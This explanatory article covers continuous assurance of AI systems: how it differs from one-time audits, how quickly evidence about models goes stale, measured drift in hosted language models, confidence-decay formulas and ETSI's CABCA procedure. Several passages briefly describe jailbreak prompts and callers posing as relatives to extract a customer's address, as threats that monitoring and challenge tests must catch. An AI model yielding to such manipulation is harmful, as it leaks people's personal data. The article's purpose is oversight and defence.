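# Continuous AI Assurance: Scope, Measurement of Confidence, and Relation to Lifecycle Certification

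## What is continuous AI assurance, and how does it differ from a one-time audit?

Continuous AI assurance is the practice of keeping a justified claim about an AI system up to date while the system, its users and its surroundings change. The claim can be any statement that other people rely on and that evidence can support or refute, such as that a scanner misses no more than a certain share of tumours or that a chatbot does not disclose its users' addresses. A traditional audit or certification assesses such a claim once, for the system as it was on a particular date. Continuous assurance involves gathering and judging evidence for as long as people rely on the claim, and withdrawing the claim when the evidence stops supporting it.

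An imaginary phone company puts a customer-support assistant on its website. A language model writes the replies, following standing instructions (the prompt) from the company's staff. The assistant can search help pages and look up a customer's account, so it handles names, addresses and payment records. A filter screens each reply before the customer sees it. The company tells its customers and the data-protection regulator that the assistant discloses a person's personal data only to that person.

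### Assurance and its neighbours

Assurance means giving others justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), distinguishes trust (whether people rely on a system) from trustworthiness (whether they should). Customers misplace their trust if they rely on an assistant that leaks information, and they lose the benefits of a sound one if they avoid it. Assurance therefore has to solve both an information problem, finding out whether the assistant deserves trust, and a communication problem, getting that finding to the people who need it in a form they can use.

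CDEI borrowed its model of an assurance engagement from accounting, and it fits the phone company well enough. An engagement has three parties: the company, which is responsible for the assistant; a practitioner, who examines it; and the users of the assurance, here the customers and the regulator. The subject matter, here the assistant's handling of personal data, must be something that can be consistently evaluated. The practitioner evaluates it against criteria, such as the relevant articles of data-protection law, using evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and gives the users a conclusion.

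An audit is one form of assurance. An auditor who checks whether the phone company follows its own policies and the law performs what CDEI calls a compliance audit. Conformity assessment determines whether a system meets specified requirements, which may come from a law or a technical standard. It includes testing, inspection and certification. CDEI placed it before a product enters the market, which works better for a product that stays the same after sale, such as a kettle, than for a chatbot. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that the requirements are met, so the company could audit its own assistant but not certify it.

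Monitoring means collecting and watching data from a running system. The company's engineers may chart the number of conversations, the time each reply takes and the share of replies that the filter blocks. This becomes assurance only when someone ties a measurement to the claim (for example, a reviewer checks a daily sample of replies for other people's data), decides beforehand what result would count against the claim, and has the authority to act on that result. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for connecting test results to deployment decisions, gives a monitor that nobody owns as an example of what can go wrong.

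An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim holds in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. For the assistant, the argument might break the company's claim into smaller ones: the account tool opens only the record of the customer who has logged in, the help pages contain no customer data, and the filter catches personal details that slip through anyway. A test result, a document or a code inspection supports each of these. If the company replaces the filter, a reader can see which part of the argument is no longer supported.

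These terms seldom apply to the language model alone. Srivastava uses "configured system" for a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. The distinction matters because two phone companies may rent the same model and only one may leak customer data, for example because only that company gave the model a tool that searches every account by surname.

### The two kinds of assurance side by side

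Suppose an auditor examines the assistant in March. She reads the access rules, interviews staff, runs thousands of test conversations and finds no disclosure. In June the company moves to a newer model, and in August it adds a tool for issuing refunds. Her report still accurately describes the assistant as it was in March, but by November that version is no longer in use.

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, called audits of this kind snapshots and argued that they suit AI poorly because a system that complies at one point may not comply later, and because human-led audits are slow compared with the systems they examine. They emphasized systems that keep learning after release, but acknowledged that many AI systems use fairly static models with periodic updates. This weakens their argument only somewhat, because a system can change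 even when its model doesn't. The phone company's model learns nothing between releases, but its staff can rewrite the prompt at any time.

Cloud service certificates show how long the gap between checks can be. According to *Designing Monitoring Systems for Continuous Certification of Cloud Services* (Lins, Schneider and colleagues, 2019), an authority usually carries out one comprehensive audit and issues a certificate valid for one to three years, with spot checks at annual surveillance audits in between. A breach of the certification requirements soon after an audit can go unnoticed for most of a year. The breach could be deliberate, as when a provider cuts its incident-response staff to save money once the auditors have left.

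Safety engineering has a stricter tradition that treats the need for updates as a bad sign. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, summarizes this static view. Engineers build enough confidence at design time to approve a system for service, and if experience in operation forces them to change the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with. That rule is reasonable for a system whose design stays fixed, but it would make any argument for the support assistant invalid, because the assistant's design changes.

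| | One-time assurance | Continuous assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the judgement | The configured system on one date | A claim about the system, across its successive versions |
| Timing | Before launch, or at a fixed interval such as a year | At a rhythm chosen for each kind of evidence, and after events named in advance |
| Who judges | Usually an auditor or certifier from outside the team | Automated checks and internal auditors, with an independent body in the stronger schemes |
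| Evidence | Documents, interviews, samples and a round of tests | The same baseline, plus logs, samples of live use, repeated tests and incident reports |
| End of the claim's validity | The expiry date, or a failed surveillance audit | Evidence that has expired, a crossed threshold, a relevant change or an incident, until someone reassesses the claim |

Continuous assurance is harder for an outside auditor than a yearly audit, because judging evidence every day requires standing access to the system. Minkkinen and colleagues concluded that continuous auditing of AI suits internal audit departments best for the time being. Lins and colleagues found the same access problem in cloud computing. Certification authorities can test a provider's infrastructure directly, but providers may refuse them access, sometimes because of data-protection law. Providers can instead collect the data themselves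 and pass it on, but they could then embellish it. The phone company would find it especially hard to give an outside auditor access, because the transcripts that would best show whether its assistant leaks personal data are full of personal data.

*Continuous auditing certification*, a white paper by Knoblauch from the European research project EU-SEC, ranks three intermediate arrangements by the confidence they offer. In the lowest, a provider continuously assesses itself without outside involvement. In the middle one, the provider combines a conventional third-party certificate with continuous self-assessment. In the highest, an independent auditing body controls both the initial certification and the continuous checks. Only the highest arrangement makes checks more frequent without losing independence, and it is also the hardest to set up.

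### What can change under a claim

The company's claim can become false or lose its support even if its wording stays the same. This can happen after a change in the system, its inputs, the people who use or attack it, the requirements, or the instruments used to measure it.

The easiest changes to picture are changes to the system, such as a new model, a rewritten prompt or an extra tool. Some happen outside the company, as when a supplier updates a model that the company rents. The configured system can also change without any change to its code, because it includes the people who work with it. For example, a staff member who used to read flagged conversations carefully may start approving them with little scrutiny when their workload grows.

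A system's inputs change even when the system does not. *Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) gives the example of a computer-vision system that tracks road vehicles and encounters new vehicle models throughout its life. The support assistant might encounter questions about a new tariff, a wave of customers writing in Polish, or a network outage that fills the queue with angry messages unlike anything in its tests.

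The assistant can become less safe even if neither it nor its typical customers change, because users and attackers learn. Someone may discover that it reveals more when a caller poses as a worried relative, and post the trick on a forum. Drift in ordinary inputs usually shows up in statistics, but a few determined attackers can defeat a safeguard without noticeably changing any average on the dashboard.

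Requirements change too. Minkkinen and colleagues pointed out that law, ethics and social norms define the standards for an audit, and that all of them shift over time. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation placed new demands on cloud services that were already running. A compliant assistant can likewise become non-compliant on the day a law takes effect.

The measuring instruments are the easiest item to overlook. McGregor and Hostetler described two ways test data lose value. The data become outdated as the world changes, and they become less useful with repeated use, because engineers who compare the scores of several versions and keep the best one are fitting the system to the test, even if they never train on it. The phone company's system could score perfectly on the leak test every month for a year while each result became less informative. If the company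 uses a second language model to grade transcripts, an update to that model can also change the score.

### What "continuous" means

In US government security practice, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, and the right frequency may differ from one safeguard to another. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7* reproduces this wording from the federal catalogue of security controls. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a similar notion for cloud services. According to Banse, Fanta and colleagues (2025), in *EMERALD*, it amounts to automatic monitoring, in which software gathers data at discrete but sufficiently frequent intervals and compares them with a reference, people analyse the deviations and start repairs, and the body that issued the certificate is told of any major failure. Hardly anyone proposes unbroken testing, which would be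 prohibitively expensive.

In practice the work consists of four activities, and each keeps its own time.

Calendar review happens on dates fixed in advance, perhaps every six months. The people responsible check three things that automatic alarms do not: whether the claim is still the right one, whether the law has changed, and whether the evidence still covers how customers use the assistant.

Monitoring is continuous or nearly so, but the interval between checks depends on what is being monitored. In the EMERALD design, software can check every five minutes whether a service uses an up-to-date version of its encryption protocol. Knoblauch likewise noted that controls on who can log in need frequent checks because people log in constantly, while other security controls can be checked less often. For the phone company, software could check the login rule on every conversation, and a person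 could read a sample of replies each day.

Scheduled challenge tests are deliberate attempts to make the claim fail. Once a quarter, hired testers might pose as a customer's former husband and try to get her new address. Monitoring covers only what real users happened to try, so a month without alarms may mean that the assistant is sound or that nobody tried to make it fail. Challenge tests also check the monitors. If the testers get the address and no alarm follows, both the assistant and the monitoring have failed, and earlier months without alarms become less reliable evidence that the assistant was sound.

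Reassessment after an event begins when something on an agreed list happens, such as a new model version, a new tool or a complaint that the assistant disclosed someone's bill. In Srivastava's scheme, each piece of evidence carries a record of the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. The phone company's leak tests depend on the model, the prompt and the account tool, while its encryption check depends on the web servers. If the company swaps the model, the leak test results are no longer valid, but the encryption check still is.

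Srivastava stated that nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions. Another weakness is that the rule protects the claim only as well as the list of dependencies describes the system. If a dependency is missing from the list, invalid evidence may still be counted.

### Where the idea came from

Continuous auditing began in accounting. In 1989, Groomer and Murthy devised a way for auditors to capture information continuously inside a company's database, according to *Continuous Auditing* (2018). The same year, a Bell Laboratories paper, *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), contrasted a continuous method for large databases with traditional audits. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper set out the general model in an auditing journal in 1991.

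Vasarhelyi (1996), in *The CPAS / CCM experiences*, later described the workings in detail. An internal audit department had identified large corporate computer systems as a potentially huge exposure. To avoid disturbing those systems, the researchers began by copying the management reports that they already produced, extracting figures from them and comparing the figures with standards. They also checked relationships between figures. In a billing system, for example,

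dollars billed = invoices received − value of failed edits ± change in retained invoices.

An alarm went off if the two sides differed by more than the threshold for that day, allowing for the season. Vasarhelyi wanted four grades of alarm, from a minor fault in the auditing system to a crisis that top management should hear about. Tests that auditors would normally run once a year could then run daily, and the auditor would step in only for exceptions. The team tried a prototype on two very large financial systems. Vasarhelyi expected the audits to be deeper and more reliable but more costly to start, and thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set good thresholds.

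Much of today's AI assurance resembles this. The one large difference is that billing figures have to balance, so arithmetic can expose an error, while the assistant's replies have no correct total to check against. Deciding whether a reply gave away personal data often takes a person with access to the facts of the case.

In a 1999 definition quoted by Minkkinen and colleagues, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants also specified who should do the work. It described continuous auditing as a method by which independent auditors give written assurance through a series of reports, issued at the same time as the events they cover or shortly afterwards.

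In safety engineering, Rushby (2008) observed in *Runtime Certification?* that traditional certification requires the software, its context and all supporting documents to be final, while modern development often leaves the configuration open until integration or even runtime. *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* went further and proposed moving some assurance and verification into operation, as "just-in-time certification" based on explicit safety cases. In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli gave the approach a lasting name in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, which includes an example from aviation. They aimed to re-examine the designers' safety assumptions while a system is in service.

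The link between continuous assurance and certificates came from cloud computing. Windhorst and Sunyaev (2013), in *Dynamic Certification of Cloud Services*, saw a contradiction between static, manual certification and automated services that move between locations on demand. Lins, Schneider and Sunyaev (2018), in *Trust is Good, Control is Better*, proposed continuous auditing of selected criteria. By 2019, Lins and colleagues could report only trials of continuous certification. The EMERALD project has since designed a certificate whose status depends on incoming evidence. It stays valid while all checks pass, and the holder must act on any deviation. Specialists disagree about whether such a certificate could replace the conventional kind.

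Minkkinen and colleagues applied these traditions to AI in 2022. They defined continuous auditing of AI as software that helps auditors by checking an AI system, automatically and with almost no delay, against the norms and standards that apply to it. They scored existing AI auditing tools and frameworks against six criteria from the accounting literature, such as automation, data collection and criteria set in advance, and found few directly suitable. In 2023, McGregor and Hostetler defined it more briefly as "continuous verification and validation of system governance requirements". Both definitions centre on automation, but someone still has to decide what an exception means for the claim, and that decision is as much a part of the practice as the software is.

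*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) found that most AI audits were still manual, laborious and one-off. It defines a system as auditable if an auditor can obtain accurate and relevant records that answer concrete questions about it. These records can be static, such as design documents, or dynamic, such as logs from training or live use. The researchers drew their requirements for auditing from two industrial projects. One was a shared platform for health data, where an auditor might ask whether the software had checked each person's consent before collecting the data. AuditMAI is a blueprint with a partial prototype, so it shows what continuous auditing would require but not whether it prevents harm. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has since written a specification for continuous auditing.

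### Two close relatives: MLOps and model risk management

MLOps (machine-learning operations) is the engineering work of running machine-learning systems, including tracking versions, automating tests and releases, and monitoring performance. Continuous assurance depends heavily on MLOps, and McGregor and Hostetler based their proposal on an analogy with it. Software teams already run automated tests after every change and hold back any release that fails. McGregor and Hostetler wanted to add requirements such as fairness to the same pipeline, expressed as datasets and measurable thresholds.

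Unlike an ordinary pipeline, their scheme also has a separate verification team hold the test data, which the engineers who build the system never see. This separation serves people who have to rely on the result. When an MLOps alert shows that replies have become slower, the phone company's engineers fix the fault and close the ticket. But when a check on the privacy claim fails, someone outside the engineering team has to be told, and the company may have to stop making the claim. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar distinction in internal auditing, where continuous monitoring is a tool for management, while continuous auditing lets the internal audit function assess risks and controls for itself.

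Engineers and auditors also need different records, so logs that are complete for an engineer's purposes can leave an auditor without the evidence they need. Waltersdorfer and colleagues judged that common MLOps tools such as MLflow, which records the settings and results of machine-learning experiments, collect data flexibly and automatically but do not capture many of the records an audit needs or provide the means to analyse them. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub and found that developers did not log measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. All 85 had shown some concern for these matters in their code or discussions, so other projects are unlikely to do better. However, public repositories may reveal little about what large companies record internally.

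Banks have a practice that comes closer, called model risk management. Supervisors expect them to validate a model before use, monitor it afterwards, compare its predictions with actual outcomes and document decisions about changes. This covers much of continuous assurance, but it focuses on the model, whereas Srivastava would focus on the whole configured system. In April 2026 US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their long-standing guidance on the subject, and a footnote in the new text excludes generative and agentic AI models. If the phone company were a bank, the guidance would cover its credit-scoring model but not the language model behind its support assistant. The bank would have to take its criteria for the assistant from elsewhere, such as data-protection law, a technical standard or its own limits.

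## How quickly does evidence about an AI system go out of date?

Evidence about an AI system does not go out of date at a fixed rate. The rate depends on what changes after the evidence is collected and on which claim the evidence supports. Researchers have observed hosted language models changing several times a year under the same name. They have also found a hospital model that ranked patients as well over the six years after its training as it had at the start.

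### Hosted language models

The phone company rents its language model from a provider, and the best-known early measurement of how such rented models change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March and on 22.1% in June. It also became harder to manipulate with a popular "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety rules), answering 78% of sensitive questions wrapped in the jailbreak in March and 31% in June.

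OpenAI had published both versions with their dates, so a careful customer could have known about that update. To catch unannounced changes, someone has to query the same model repeatedly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints, the addresses where ten providers served particular models to other people's software, every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the next word or word fragment. Because these probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, the researchers compared each 24-hour period with the one before it and flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level.

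The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at one provider, Fireworks, and zero at OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints contributed 6.9 endpoint-years. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. The researchers say they contacted four providers. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

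Most endpoints hide their token probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost tied. A tiny change in the model then tips the answer toward one of them. The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. This is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but eight events in so short a window are compatible with a rate anywhere from one to nearly five. Together AI's public log confirmed one of the eight changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model.

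A model can change while its name stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. They also scored nine model providers on their disclosures after launch. All nine offered versioned names and seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published evaluation. Only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence behind it.

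Even a dated version of a model may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how strongly a model acting as judge shapes the preferences of an agent that adapts to its verdicts. The researchers ran it eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge. The measured influence averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. After checking the protocol and the model's name, they concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. That is possible, but a change in reply format that their software could no longer read could also explain an exact zero every time. Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same dated version from June to December 2025 and detected no change.

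### Telling real and harmful changes from the rest

A language model can give different answers to the same question on the same day, so some disagreement between two test dates is not evidence that the model changed. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between March and June, but the March version disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time when asked twice, and the June version 7.0%. About 20 percentage points of the difference therefore came from the update. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes a fuller way to measure this baseline, with 20 or 30 repetitions of each prompt on a model that is not being updated.

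*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on drift, including a test by Kirgis and colleagues in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months, although the model's name stayed the same. It notes that none of the studies it reviews gives the resolution of its measurements. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell a small real change from noise.

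The scoring tool can also create an apparent change, or hide one. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 programming problems and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. When everything except the code was removed, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70%. The first result supports the claim that software running GPT-4's replies automatically would have broken, and the second supports the claim that the June version wrote better code.

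The choice of test questions mattered as much in the prime-number task. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only primes. The March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", so a change in the usual answer looked like a collapse in mathematical skill. They tested 500 composite numbers without small factors and concluded that all four model versions were guessing. The 84.0% and 51.1% figures come from a later version of the study, after Chen and colleagues had added composite numbers. However, more than half of the composites in the range they used are even, and the March model could easily identify those.

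Narayanan and Kapoor argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its capability had not. This distinction matters less for assurance than for the debate over whether GPT-4 had got worse, because a claim such as the phone company's is about behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that a change in behaviour can break products built on the model.

A real change in behaviour may still be harmless. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, contains a simple measure of how much an update alters a system's decisions:

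D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces, such as answering, declining or passing the customer to a person. Suppose the phone company replays 1,000 stored requests and the new version treats 30 differently, so D is 0.03. If 25 of those 30 are callers whom the new version correctly hands over and the old one tried to help by itself, most of the change is an improvement. The replay shows which 30 conversations someone should read. D cannot detect a change within one type of outcome. If both versions answer a question and only the new one includes a stranger's address, that request adds nothing to D.

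Changes to deployed AI systems vary widely in their effects. One change that Chauvin and colleagues flagged in 2025 probably did no harm, because it altered how a provider displayed the model's output but left the probabilities as they were. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded replies from its Claude models. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

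### Regressions that an overall score hides

An average can improve while something important gets worse. In July 2023, OpenAI staff acknowledged that some tasks might have suffered even though most of GPT-4's metrics had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

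Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, looked for hidden regressions across seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts covering login security, data checking and structured output, and ran each three to five times through Claude's website. They checked the replies by running the code where they could and by inspection elsewhere. Code for logins and database queries remained stable across models. Most of the problems involved JSON, a strict text format that programs use to exchange data. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra layers, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. A company that judged these models by their overall coding ability could have upgraded and then found that its other software could no longer read the replies.

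Chishti and colleagues give no pass rates, so their test shows which kinds of fault to look for but not how common they are. Most of their comparisons are between different models, which a customer would expect to differ. They saw one possible silent change, when a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. But identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could explain it. They also misread a study that compared two dated versions of GPT-4, saying that the 2023 fall in runnable code happened without a version change.

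### Predictive models

Models that predict a number or category can lose accuracy even if nobody updates them, because the data they receive changes. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift, in which the inputs change (for example, a laboratory buys new instruments and its readings shift), from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes (for example, a new treatment guideline alters which patients recover).

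In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how AI models age, using 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, air travel and finance. They paired each dataset with four standard types of model, for 128 combinations, and ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they trained a model on a year of data, let a random amount of time pass, and compared its error then with its error when new. They left out datasets with abrupt changes and models that predicted poorly to begin with. Quality degraded in 91% of the combinations.

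*High Time for Pathology AI* rightly warns that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade, though people often quote it as a forecast. The shapes of the curves are more informative. Some models stayed accurate for years, some got steadily worse, and some failed suddenly after performing well for a long time. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simple regression on the same data remained accurate. Changes in the data alone therefore cannot predict when evidence about a model will go out of date.

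In a more recent case, a falling score overstated how much a model had aged. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that predicts which medical bills an insurer will refuse. Its PR-AUC, a measure that depends on how common refusals are, fell from 0.881 in the first month after training to 0.777 over the full twelve months, while the share of bills refused dropped from 44.8% to 33.0%. ROC-AUC, a related measure that does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035, so much of the apparent ageing came from the drop in refusals.

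Moving a model to a new site can reduce its performance as much as a year's delay does. When the same researchers withheld 24 of their 123 healthcare providers from training and tested the model on those, PR-AUC was 0.677. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of AI for detecting antibiotic resistance, cites a well-conducted study in which a model's ability to separate cases fell from above 0.93 to about 0.77 on external data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Evidence from one hospital may therefore already be out of date for another when it is published. It can also go out of date at the original hospital because, as *Validation is not enough* argues, routine care rarely preserves the conditions of the original validation.

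### A decay rate for evidence

If evidence weakened at a known speed, a company could work out when to test again. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a formula for this. They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence E justifies a decision D, such as keeping a system in service. An organisation acts on the decision only while this confidence exceeds a threshold τ, which it fixes in advance and sets higher where mistakes would do more harm. Without new evidence, confidence falls approximately as

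Conf(D | E(t)) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

where Conf₀ is the confidence at time t₀, when the evidence was fresh, and λ is a decay rate specific to the domain. A simple classifier in a steady setting would have a small λ, and an AI agent in a fast-moving market a large one. Srivastava and Sah want organisations to set the interval between reassessments from a measured λ instead of from the calendar.

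Suppose the phone company's leak tests in March leave it 0.95 confident that it may keep the assistant running, the company's threshold is 0.80, and λ is 0.10 per month. After three months, confidence is 0.95 × e^(−0.3), or 0.70, which is below the threshold. Confidence reaches the threshold after ln(0.95 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 0.10 = 1.7 months, so the company should repeat the tests within about seven weeks.

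Srivastava and Sah also state that confidence should fall towards the level someone would have with no evidence, but the formula's exponential curve falls to zero. The two agree only if that level is zero. If the company would have had a confidence of 0.5 without any tests, the curve should flatten out at 0.5, and the deadline moves from 1.7 months to 4.1 months.

| Assumed λ (per month) | Months until retest if confidence falls towards 0 | Months until retest if it falls towards 0.5 |
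|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.6 | 20.3 |
| 0.10 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The answer ranges from under a month to well over a year and a half, depending on numbers the company would have to guess. Nobody appears to have estimated λ for any system. Srivastava and Sah call the exponential form illustrative, acknowledge that real decay is often discontinuous, and have not tested their framework on actual decisions. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI agents, applies the same curve without measuring a rate and justifies it by claiming that decay starts slowly and then accelerates. But exponential decay is fastest at the start and then slows. In the example above, confidence drops by 0.09 in the first month and by 0.03 in the twelfth.

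Some kinds of evidence age faster than others, but elapsed time is a poor substitute for knowing what has changed. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) states, "Age is not an effect size". It gives the example of a software repair test on which GPT-4o scored 33.2% and its successor GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though the testing set-up also changed. A general claim about what AI can do became outdated when GPT-5 arrived, but the claim about GPT-4o remained true.

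The formula can be connected with data by assuming that changes occur at random at a constant average rate and that each one voids the evidence completely. The chance that the evidence still holds after time t is then e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of change. The 2025 survey found 0.86 changes per year, which gives a λ of about 0.07 per month and a 42% chance that an endpoint goes a year without changing. This estimate is crude because the survey counted harmless changes along with harmful ones, the rate varied from zero to 2.2 between providers, and no survey of endpoints can detect changes that customers make to their own prompts and tools.

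Even with a perfect λ, the smooth curve would describe an average over many unmonitored systems. The phone company's model changed on one day in June, but the formula gives a confidence of 0.70 the day before and practically the same the day after. If nothing else had changed, 0.70 was too low before the change, when the March tests still described the system in use, and much too high afterward, when they described a model the company had just removed. A company that knows when changes happen should hold its confidence roughly level between them and lower it as soon as one occurs. Srivastava's R-BED ties evidence to named changes as well as to dates, and *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly calls for explicit conditions under which evidence expires.

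A smooth decay curve describes gradual drift in a population better, but still only roughly. Vela and colleagues found that some error curves stayed flat, some models failed suddenly, and some errors shrank again over time.

### Evidence that lasts for years

Evidence about a fixed model can stay valid for a long time if the setting is steady. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model, trained on data from 2016 and 2017, that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The model ran unchanged on data from 2018 to 2023, and its score for ranking patients by likelihood of admission averaged 0.875, against 0.860 in training. Retraining it every six months would have raised the average only to 0.893.

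The same model did much worse at predicting how many beds the hospital would need. Its average daily error rose from 0.04 in training to 7.42 in the simulation. The training error was artificially low because the model had already seen those patients, but the gap is still large. The hospital's evidence that the model ranked patients well remained valid for all six years, but its evidence about bed planning went out of date within that time. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

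Some hosted language models may be as steady. No changes were detected at OpenAI in 2025, which is encouraging, but 6.9 endpoint-years of observation are too few to rule out a rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Customers can get firmer evidence where the provider allows it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployed model by a fingerprint computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the model is bit-for-bit identical to the one they tested.

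A fingerprint fixes the model, but everything around it can still change, including the customers, the attackers and the law. The fingerprint is also useful only while someone still serves that version. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed the same model until September. A company that wants to rely on old evidence for years may therefore have to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

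## How does a continuous assurance cycle work?

Evidence about an AI system can go out of date on any day, so an organisation that relies on such evidence needs a procedure for replacing it. ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), sets out such a procedure, called CABCA. An organisation first gathers the requirements that apply to its AI system and turns them into measurements with limits. Software then repeats the measurements, compares them with the limits and updates a status, such as "conformant", for people outside the team.

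ETSI designed CABCA with the EU's AI Act in mind. This 2024 law places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and obliges their providers to keep monitoring them after release. The Act does not prescribe CABCA, but ETSI presents the method as one way to meet the Act's intent and expects later standards to require continuous assessment. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) notes that TS 104 008 defines no reassessment triggers specific to language models and is not a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to give a law technical detail.

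### From legal text to a number

ETSI explains its method with two invented companies. ACME Support Solutions makes an assistant that reads incoming support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for human agents. The main risk is that the model puts personal data, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, in its summaries or the system's logs.

In the first step, scoping, the provider collects the requirements that laws, standards, industry guidelines and its own policies place on the system. If two requirements conflict, binding law prevails over harmonised standards, which prevail over industry practice and internal policy. ACME draws on the GDPR's article on data protection by design and the AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It condenses them into the single goal of keeping readable personal data out of outputs and logs.

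The second step, which ETSI calls operationalisation, turns that goal into something software can check. ACME first names the qualities at stake (privacy and accountability) and identifies the risks to them. It then requires that answers and logs contain no readable personal data. To test this, it measures the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, and sets a limit of 0.5%. The scanner uses a model to find names and pattern matching to find details such as phone numbers. It checks the live logs and a sample of outputs every week and after each new release, and ACME keeps the evidence for 180 days.

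All of these choices go into one machine-readable file, which documents them for people and configures the software. Stakeholders approve the file before the checks begin. A provider that builds on someone else's model can include a measurement that queries the supplier's assessment results. The phone company could use this to track the status of its rented model, but only if the supplier offered such results.

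ACME's report for July 2025 gives a rate of 0.3%, marks the result as a pass and declares the assistant "conformant". It links the result to a stored evidence file and to the two laws.

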